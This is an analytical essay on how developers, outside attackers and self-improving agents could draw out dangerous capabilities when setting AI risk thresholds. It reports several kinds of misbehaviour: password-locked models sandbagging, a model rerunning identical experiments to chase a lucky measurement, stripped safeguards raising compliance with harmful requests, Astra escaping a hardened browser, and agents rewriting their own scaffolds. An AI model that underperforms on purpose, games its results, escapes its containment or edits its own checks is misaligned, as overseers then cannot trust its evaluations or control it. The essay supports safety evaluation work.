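An AI company's evaluation team is a small part of the company and, for AI research, probably gets less out of a model than the engineers who use it every day. These engineers have real problems to solve, know the company's code, and build their own scaffolds, which they can keep improving for months. Their employer also wants them to succeed. Anthropic has argued that scarce technical talent gives it a strong incentive to have its models take over as much of its staff's work as possible. Google reasons similarly when it treats itself as the reference actor for automated research.

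Everyday use inside the company is thus a form of elicitation, and Anthropic has come to rely on it for its research threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe through automated research "very low" for Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The formal tests gave that rating little support. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most items. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the designer had set as the mark for an entry-level researcher.

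Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It allowed for further elicitation by asking them whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

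Outside reviewers thought this evidence too weak. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, staff of that organisation, which measures what AI models can do, made several objections to the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw almost none would have ticked the same box.
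- Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. In METR's original review this was a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.
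- The survey's title and opening line told staff that it would help rule a risk level in or out, and the key table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

The sample size was a smaller concern. METR also doubted that ruling out full automation is enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR had learned from controlled trials with software developers to distrust people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limit of what elicitation might achieve with a model they had not used for long. This weakens the case for using the company as the reference actor. Its staff may well be the best people in the world at getting research out of a model, but the survey relied on their ability to forecast what three more months would bring, which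 is a different skill.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without a credible report of the model automating any important field. The reviewers therefore accepted the developer's verdict mainly because of work that people outside the company had done with the model after its release. A company doesn't have such evidence when it first has to decide about a new model, and it never gets it for a model it keeps internal.

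Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had in February, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold was that staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. In one documented case, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing the useful work, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had assigned several full-time employees to problems like these for months, and did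 not believe that better elicitation would generally solve them.

That last observation is stronger evidence than any answer in the survey. People with full access had tried for months to remove a weakness and failed, which is close to what a reference actor's failure should look like. But outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the overall judgment based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and the company conceded that the basis for such a judgment is hard to explain.

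The same difficulty affected its second test, whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, which had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster in the recent period than before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains to human research, but it kept the details confidential. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. By its calculation, doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

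The August report covered an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff use both models heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company still judged that the pace of progress had not doubled, but was "less confident in this assessment" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the rating for automated research as "low", one step up from February.

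Anthropic had also built a test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic would expect about 85% from a model able to replace its research staff. CoBench is a promising way to turn in-house experience into a repeatable test, but diagnosing a known problem is only part of research and provides little evidence of how well a model would choose which problem to work on.

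### Limits of in-house use

Unlike a test before deployment, in-house use provides evidence only once the model is already doing the company's research. If a model were over the threshold, it would be speeding up AI development during the weeks it took staff to find out. Anthropic now reviews a model before using it widely inside the company, and it first deployed Model 2 only in places with better controls. But thezvi points out that this early review is much shorter and depends mostly on evidence from older versions of the model.

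Staff also draw out only the abilities they want. A team that spends six months getting a model to write better training code learns a lot about its research ability but almost nothing about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. To assess dangers like that, the company has to rely on its evaluators and whatever specialists they hire.

Commercial incentives complicate things further. A company gains from a model that does excellent research, so it will push elicitation hard. But it gains nothing from announcing that the model has crossed a threshold, which can bring new obligations and delay. Its elicitation may therefore be excellent while its interpretation of the results leans towards reassurance. This can happen without bad faith if the company simply examines unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. METR did not believe the February follow-ups had put strong pressure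 on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

Outside review helps, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It did not veto or remove anything, and METR hopes to limit such rights to removing sensitive information. Thezvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

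OpenAI, however, rated its own model Astra Critical and accepted the delay, so the incentive evidently doesn't always decide the outcome. But a model's escape from a hardened browser is less open to interpretation than its ability to replace a junior researcher.

### Whether anyone else can get more

The evaluator standard also depends on the developer's evaluators doing at least as well as everyone else, and the record of published tests is discouraging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then built a scaffold called Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The first result came from professionals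 who were trying to measure a dangerous ability, though not from OpenAI's own evaluators, who might have done better.

One response is to recruit the outsiders. For *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, opened two public hacking competitions to AI agents built by independent teams and paid for good results. The best AI teams finished ahead of most of the human ones, and Petrov and Volkov proposed such bounties as a complement to in-house testing. A developer could run one before each important decision, but it could not easily give the crowd a helpful-only copy of a model it already suspects is dangerous. Its own evaluators would therefore keep better access, while the crowd would contribute a wider range of ideas.

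More ideas from more people may not help if the model is performing below its ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough, and it sometimes unlocked other hidden skills. When they could grade answers but had no good examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, still often worked.

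The result was encouraging for developers, who can fine-tune any model they like, but the problem was fairly easy because the researchers had built the lock themselves and the model was not resisting its removal. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made a sturdier lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable where good examples are missing, for instance when a model is better at the task than any human who could demonstrate it. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about new kinds of software flaw, since nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Research-capable AI will reach this limit sooner than most AI, because its value lies in finding things its users don't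 know.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle determine the risk of human misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. The authors think this is more plausible when evaluators have something attackers lack, such as models without safety training or the ability to fine-tune for dangerous skills. But evaluators have this advantage only while the weights are secure. If someone leaks or steals them, attackers are on "essentially the same footing as the evaluators".

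The developer's verdict then depends on its security as well as its evaluators. Even if no customer is likely to elicit more from the model than the evaluators can, the developer still has to show either that nobody can steal the model or that its evaluators would outperform the thieves.

The second claim is harder to defend when the thieves are more capable. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states, whose abilities are partly secret and therefore hard to compare. They add that a skilled attacker has little reason to spend heavily on eliciting a model that can't do much more than the attacker's own staff, unless it can automate their work on a large scale. A model that can replace a research team can do that, so the models for which this standard matters most would also attract the most determined outside effort.

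## Outside attackers with fine-tuning access or stolen weights as the standard

If a developer can't show that its evaluators would outperform every outsider, it could instead set the threshold by what outsiders could elicit. By this standard, a model is too dangerous once a plausible attacker could bring it up to the danger level for some route to harm. The standard is appealing for misuse because attackers are the people who would do the damage. But "an attacker" could mean a teenager with a subscription or an intelligence service with the weights and a data centre. Dividing attackers by their access helps because access determines which of the developer's safeguards still work.

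### Three grades of access

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. They can also train it to refuse harmful requests, add external controls such as content filters and monitors, and decide who may use it.

An ordinary user faces all of these. They can still write clever prompts, build a scaffold and make thousands of attempts, but the developer sees the requests and can limit their number or close the account. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes the model dangerous, the developer can withdraw the model. Ordinary access still matters because many people have it. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was based on the danger of large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and the company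 judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that.

Ordinary use of a model can also produce an imitation that the original's developer cannot withdraw or otherwise control, though the imitation may well be weaker. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September that six China-based AI companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

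A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies training examples, and the developer trains and hosts a private copy of the model. The developer can inspect the examples, test the copy, filter its output and delete it. However, it can no longer assume that customers are running the model it tested. Dombrowski and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data look harmless, so the developer would have to test each new copy as well as inspect the examples.

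Someone who has the weights can do all this without the developer. Filters, monitoring and account rules no longer apply, and further training can undo refusals or restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief would need: the model's architecture, or internal structure, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $100,000 would buy more than 20 billion tokens.

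Once the weights are stolen, the developer can't withdraw the model when better techniques appear, but it may still have a little influence over where the model runs. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says large or heavily used models are more likely to need commercial data centres. A takedown request might therefore have some effect, though not on a state with its own data centres.

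| Access | What the attacker can change | What the developer can still do | What the developer has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Prompts, scaffolds, number of attempts | Filter, monitor, limit use, close accounts, withdraw the model | Control over any model trained on its outputs |
| Fine-tuning service | The same, plus the behaviour of a private copy | Inspect training data, test and delete the copy, filter its output | Assurance that customers use the model it tested |
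| Possession of the weights | Everything | Ask data centres to stop hosting the model | Filters, monitoring, limits and withdrawal |

Theft and open release give the same access, but to different numbers of people. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that publishing a stolen model would harm a state diplomatically, so a state that stole one would probably keep it to itself. The reference actor would then be one organisation, whereas after an open release it is everyone who can download the weights, including research groups that publish what they learn.

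### What refusals hide

An attacker's advantage over an ordinary user has two parts. Let U be an ordinary user, E the developer's evaluators with a helpful-only model, and T a thief with the weights. Then:

C(M, T) − C(M, U) = [C(M, E) − C(M, U)] + [C(M, T) − C(M, E)]

Some of the ability a thief gets from stolen weights was already in the model but hidden by its refusals. The thief can add more through further training, better scaffolds or more attempts. A developer that already tests a helpful-only model has accounted for the hidden ability and needs to worry only about what the thief adds.

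Dombrowski and colleagues compared Llama-3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. One test used harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Another used 283 openly harmful questions to see how often the model would answer instead of refusing. Multiplying a model's accuracy on the harmless questions by its compliance rate on the harmful ones gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help a user could get.

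Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, going from 5% to 95% compliance would raise the combined measure from 0.04 to 0.81.

The original models scored below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the model refused less often. With the safeguards removed, the danger grew with model size, but anyone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase between the smallest model and the largest.

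Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. A model might answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, which would make the product too high. The measure also tests only what a model knows, and carrying out an attack takes more than knowledge.

For automated AI research, the first bracket is probably close to zero. Models don't normally refuse to write training code or plan experiments, so removing refusals reveals little new research ability. If a thief can get more AI research out of a model than its evaluators did, nearly all of the difference must come from the second bracket.

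### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI measured both parts before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who could not build a similar model from scratch but had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models. They made versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused, and trained it further in biology and hacking.

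The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, with help from a web browser. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, its score rose from zero, when it refused to answer, to above the human expert baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High level, did better than the model on all but one of the internal biology tests. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average.

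The hacking scores improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and then tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, such as choosing among several possible next steps, never added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

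The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse could not improve its results. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Training on hacking problems did little to fix these. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach High capability in either the biological and chemical domain or cybersecurity.

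This is about as serious an attempt to imitate a well-funded attacker as any developer has published. Few criminals could match OpenAI's training methods. A real attacker might still do better in other ways, since Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds, had little specialised data and did not repeat the early stage of training with the biological material OpenAI had filtered out. So the result isn't a reliable upper bound even for 2025, and it can't cover techniques invented since.

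The study also left out the threshold for AI self-improvement, because Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from High there and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change this. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it would not be for a model already close to the threshold, because a small gain might push it across.

### What $36 can buy

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from a much smaller budget. The attacker had an openly available coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on a single H100 chip (or the equivalent), at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside advice, so any improvement had to come from the model's own attempts and from knowing whether each one had worked.

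On 36 test problems from a hacking competition for high-school students, the basic agent succeeded 58% of the time with one attempt. Within the $36 budget, the best strategy improved this rate by more than 40%, to above about 81%. Some of the gain came from allowing more attempts, but letting the model revise its instructions after each failure worked better than repeating the same attempt. Even an evaluator who reports the success rate over many attempts may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do.

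Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing power an attacker uses to improve an agent beforehand from what the attacker uses during the attack. Computing power used during the attack helps mainly when the attacker can start again after a failure. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they like, but someone attacking a login page may lock the account after a few mistakes, so they have to prepare the agent in advance, which costs more. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a well-funded attacker could afford their 367 attempts when searching open-source code, but that this many attempts would attract attention on a live network.

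Spending $36 achieved more than a budget of a million dollars or more, but the two studies had different starting points. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively, ran it at its highest reasoning setting and counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. Wei and colleagues started with a weaker model, a basic scaffold and one attempt. The gap between an attacker and an evaluator therefore depends heavily on how much the evaluator has already done. A developer that tests lightly leaves cheap gains for others to find, but more thorough testing may exhaust these and leave only expensive ones.

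*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports reporting results as a curve over spending, much as the UK's AI Security Institute does. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, success rose steadily as the budget for each challenge increased. On defensive investigations, the strongest models came close to their best performance within about 20 tool calls. A threshold that specifies an attacker but no budget doesn't account for how much more that attacker could achieve by spending more.

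Neither study measured AI research, and hacking is an unusually favourable case for cheap elicitation because success is easy to check. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster. But finding out whether a new training method works in a large model can take a large training run, and an attacker would have to pay for 50 runs to try it 50 times.

### The compute limit on thieves

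A model counts as dangerous for automated research only if it speeds up AI progress, which takes more than doing well on research tasks. An attacker therefore needs some resources to draw the research ability out of the model and usually far more to turn that ability into better AI.

Suppose a stolen model can work as a researcher and each copy needs eight chips to run. A criminal group rents 1,000 chips and uses half to run the model and half for experiments. It gets 62 artificial researchers who share 500 chips for their experiments. If the next generation of models takes three months to train on 100,000 chips, the group would need 50 years to train it on those 500. A state with 200,000 chips and the same split gets 12,500 researchers and can finish the training run in three months.

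The criminals may be better than the developer's evaluators at getting research out of each copy, but this barely affects the result, because even if they made every copy ten times as productive, they would still have only 500 chips for experiments. Anthropic similarly estimated that staff who felt four times as productive did not double the company's progress.

A stolen model supplies research labour, which is what makes it worth stealing, but it doesn't come with chips, the training data or most of the knowledge that went into making it. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else about the methods, unless the company had trained the model on its own internal documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that such knowledge is harder to take in one go because it is spread across code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's heads.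 That also makes it harder to protect, since some of it can leak in a brief conversation. But Banerjee notes that anyone who can steal a model's weights has quite possibly stolen many of these secrets too.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with a lot, though they may be able to copy those methods. On this view, theft is most useful to an organisation that already has chips and skilled staff and is somewhat behind. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging state could steal to speed up its own programme by the same amount. Limits on experiments may make the thief's gain smaller, but even a smaller gain could matter. Carlsmith's plan depends on developers being able to slow down while AI is useful and not yet too dangerous,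 and slowing down is much harder to justify if a rival is running a copy of the same model.

For automated research, then, the plausible outside attacker is a state or a large state-backed company. Small groups can still use a stolen research-capable model for attacks that need few chips, such as breaking into company networks.

### How much security would stop whom

Whether these attackers can get the weights depends on the developer's security. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

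- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are making a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, of the kind that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

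SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in use for production. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

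Experts disagreed most about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The levels are useful vocabulary, but given this disagreement, SL4 and SL5 can't be treated as tested guarantees.

For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4. It would base the exact requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers under such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. The reasoning seems to be that if one developer stole another's model, the victim would suffer a commercial loss, but the thief would still have to make a strong safety argument before using the model. A state outside the regime could remove the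 safeguards and run the model as fast as its chips allowed.

Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach a given level of security before continuing development. It worries that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, gives another reason for linking automated research to protection against states. Painter argues that once AI systems can improve AI, a company can no longer say with confidence which other dangerous abilities those systems lack, so it should immediately prepare for the most serious threats.

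Current security is well short of that. Citing two people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. If the report is right, both companies can probably keep out criminals but can't count on stopping a capable state.

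### Does good security make the thief irrelevant?

One could object that if security is good enough to prevent theft of the weights, a developer could ignore what thieves might elicit from the model and consider only what customers can do.

This is right in principle, and it suggests that the reference actor for stolen weights should be the strongest attacker whom the developer's security would probably not stop. At both SL3 and SL4, that attacker is a leading state that has made the theft a top priority. Moving from SL3 to SL4 still helps, because it should stop most routine state operations, which are far more common. A developer with reliable SL5 protection could leave thieves out of the calculation, but no developer appears to have it.

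The developer also has to protect the weights for as long as they remain dangerous, because a single theft is enough to lose them. RAND scores the feasibility of a single operation, but a state can keep trying. If each operation has an independent 2% chance of success, fifty of them have a 64% chance of at least one success. Attackers are also improving. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen less-resourced attackers in particular, so security that keeps out a criminal syndicate today may not keep out the same syndicate with a better model. OpenAI's Astra has already broken out of a hardened browser.

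### Does a state attacker rule out every strong model?

The opposite worry is that a state could do so much with a stolen model that no strong model would ever pass. Any AI good enough for alignment research would also help a state with its own research, so the usable band would disappear.

A model can pass a test that assumes a powerful attacker. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and OpenAI's own training methods, and gpt-oss still came out below the High threshold. But gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of the tests, so it was probably too weak to do much alignment research on its own. Its result therefore doesn't show that any model in the usable band could pass.

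A more useful reply is to ask what the stolen model would add to the thief's existing abilities. Many states already have skilled hackers, and some may have weapons scientists, so a model that would transform a small group's abilities might add little to theirs. Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked how far gpt-oss went beyond other open models. They also warned that a series of releases can each add a little risk and together reach a High or Critical level, which is the main weakness of this approach. The comparison is less reassuring for automated research, because a state that is behind in AI lacks what the stolen model would provide.

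With today's security, the objection is therefore serious for models that can automate AI research. A developer that took the threat of a state attacker seriously would have to treat such a model as too dangerous until it could protect the weights. Better security would raise the upper edge again without weakening the model, and so would an agreement that brought the strongest rivals under the same safety rules. Painter says the original idea of these policies was to halt further development until the protections were ready, but he thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else has.

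Even perfect protection against theft would not prevent harm that the model causes by itself. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it held that the dangers behind its lower AI research threshold, which concerned entry-level research work, came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from the inside and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Inside the company, the model already has chips, data and access to the research.

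## A deployed agent that builds its own tools as the standard

A model with that kind of access can use it to improve its own performance. The deployed agent is therefore a third candidate for the reference actor, and it is also the model being assessed. By this standard, a model is too dangerous once it could reach the danger level for at least one route to harm using everything it could build, run or train while doing its job. No human attacker takes part, so this is a case for what Redwood Research calls generalization-bounding elicitation.

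### How an agent elicits itself

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a training method stops working in large models. The agent writes a script that extracts the relevant measurements from thousands of log files. After making the same mistake twice, it adds a check to the code that controls its own work. It starts ten copies of itself to test ten explanations at once, runs them on chips that are idle overnight, and trains a small model to sort the results.

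The agent needs no hostile intent to do any of this. A good human researcher with the same access would do much the same, and an instruction to do the research well gives the agent a reason to do it. But the improvements can also be used outside the task. A script that searches a large codebase for bugs may also find security flaws, and copies that can divide up experiments can divide up other work.

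Each of these means needs permissions or resources that a test may lack.

| Means | What the agent needs | What a test may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tools | Permission to write and run code | Enough time for the tools to repay the effort |
| Rewriting its scaffold | Write access to the code that runs it, and logs or scores to learn from | Write access, since testers keep the scaffold fixed to compare models |
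| Running many copies | Permission to start new sessions, and a place to share results | A large enough token budget |
| Spending idle compute | Access to the system that assigns jobs to chips | Any spare chips |
| Fine-tuning another model | That model's weights, training data, chips and several hours | Most or all of these |

A two-hour test with one graphics processor, like the RNA task that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, gives an agent time to build a few tools but is too short for the ten-hour to two-week projects that researchers have given agents.

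### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a coding agent the job of improving its own program code. The agent started with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds:

1. It picked an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions that scored well and had few successful descendants.
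2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of a failed task and proposed one improvement.
3. The agent wrote the improvement into its own code.
4. The system tested the new version on software problems and archived it if it could still edit code.

The underlying models did not change during a run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the agent used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the problems, and its success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

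Two comparison runs show where the gain on SWE-bench came from. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements didn't help produce further ones, the best version reached 39%. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, it reached 23%. Most of the gain therefore came from a long search that kept an archive of versions, and self-improvement added the last 11 points. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for each comparison run.

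The changes were ordinary. For example, the agent learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The 30-point gain was over a deliberately bare starting version. The final version did about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed, so skilled evaluators could have got a similar result from the model.

The new scaffold also worked with a model that had not helped build it. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. An evaluator who used only the original scaffold would have seen no progress between the two models. On Polyglot, though, a similar swap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A model may start work with useful tools that earlier models built, but how much they help varies a lot.

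In this system, people had fixed the procedure for deciding what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, made that procedure part of the code the agent could edit. On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the old one. It did much better outside coding. On predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers, its median score over five runs rose from zero to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-built reviewer. On designing rewards for training a simulated robot, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

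The zero is misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. When the researchers adapted the older system to these two tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the difference from the new system was not statistically significant. The main advance was that the agent no longer needed people to adapt it. The improved procedure also worked on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, where the original procedure had achieved almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that they kept the models and tests fixed, and that they have not established that such improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

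### Agents that train other models

Training can add to a model's abilities, whereas a scaffold can only draw on those it already has. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model of up to 4 billion parameters, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The researchers repeated this for four raw models and seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

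The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that their makers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. With no training, the raw models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Agents did far better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google built a general assistant and the agent optimised for one test, but a narrow helper may be all an agent needs to get past an obstacle in its work. Training one can also be cheap. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a model's score on a coding test from zero to 37.3% in under ten hours, for $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 in chip rental.

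Results improved quickly with newer agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had averaged 9.9%. By November 2026, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could raise one of the raw models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. That closes about 79% of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed about 36%, but that figure covers all four models, so the comparison is rough.

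Better scaffolds account for some of the progress in this field. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that help agents search for data, keep records or follow a fixed workflow. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks for training the agents, which builds skill at post-training into the model. An agent trained this way would need less help from its scaffold, so a test with a plain scaffold would miss less of its ability.

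### Automated alignment researchers

The same methods can serve alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up, submitted its code to an automated monitor for approval and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

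The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement held on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers' ideas.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working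 for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the cost of chips.

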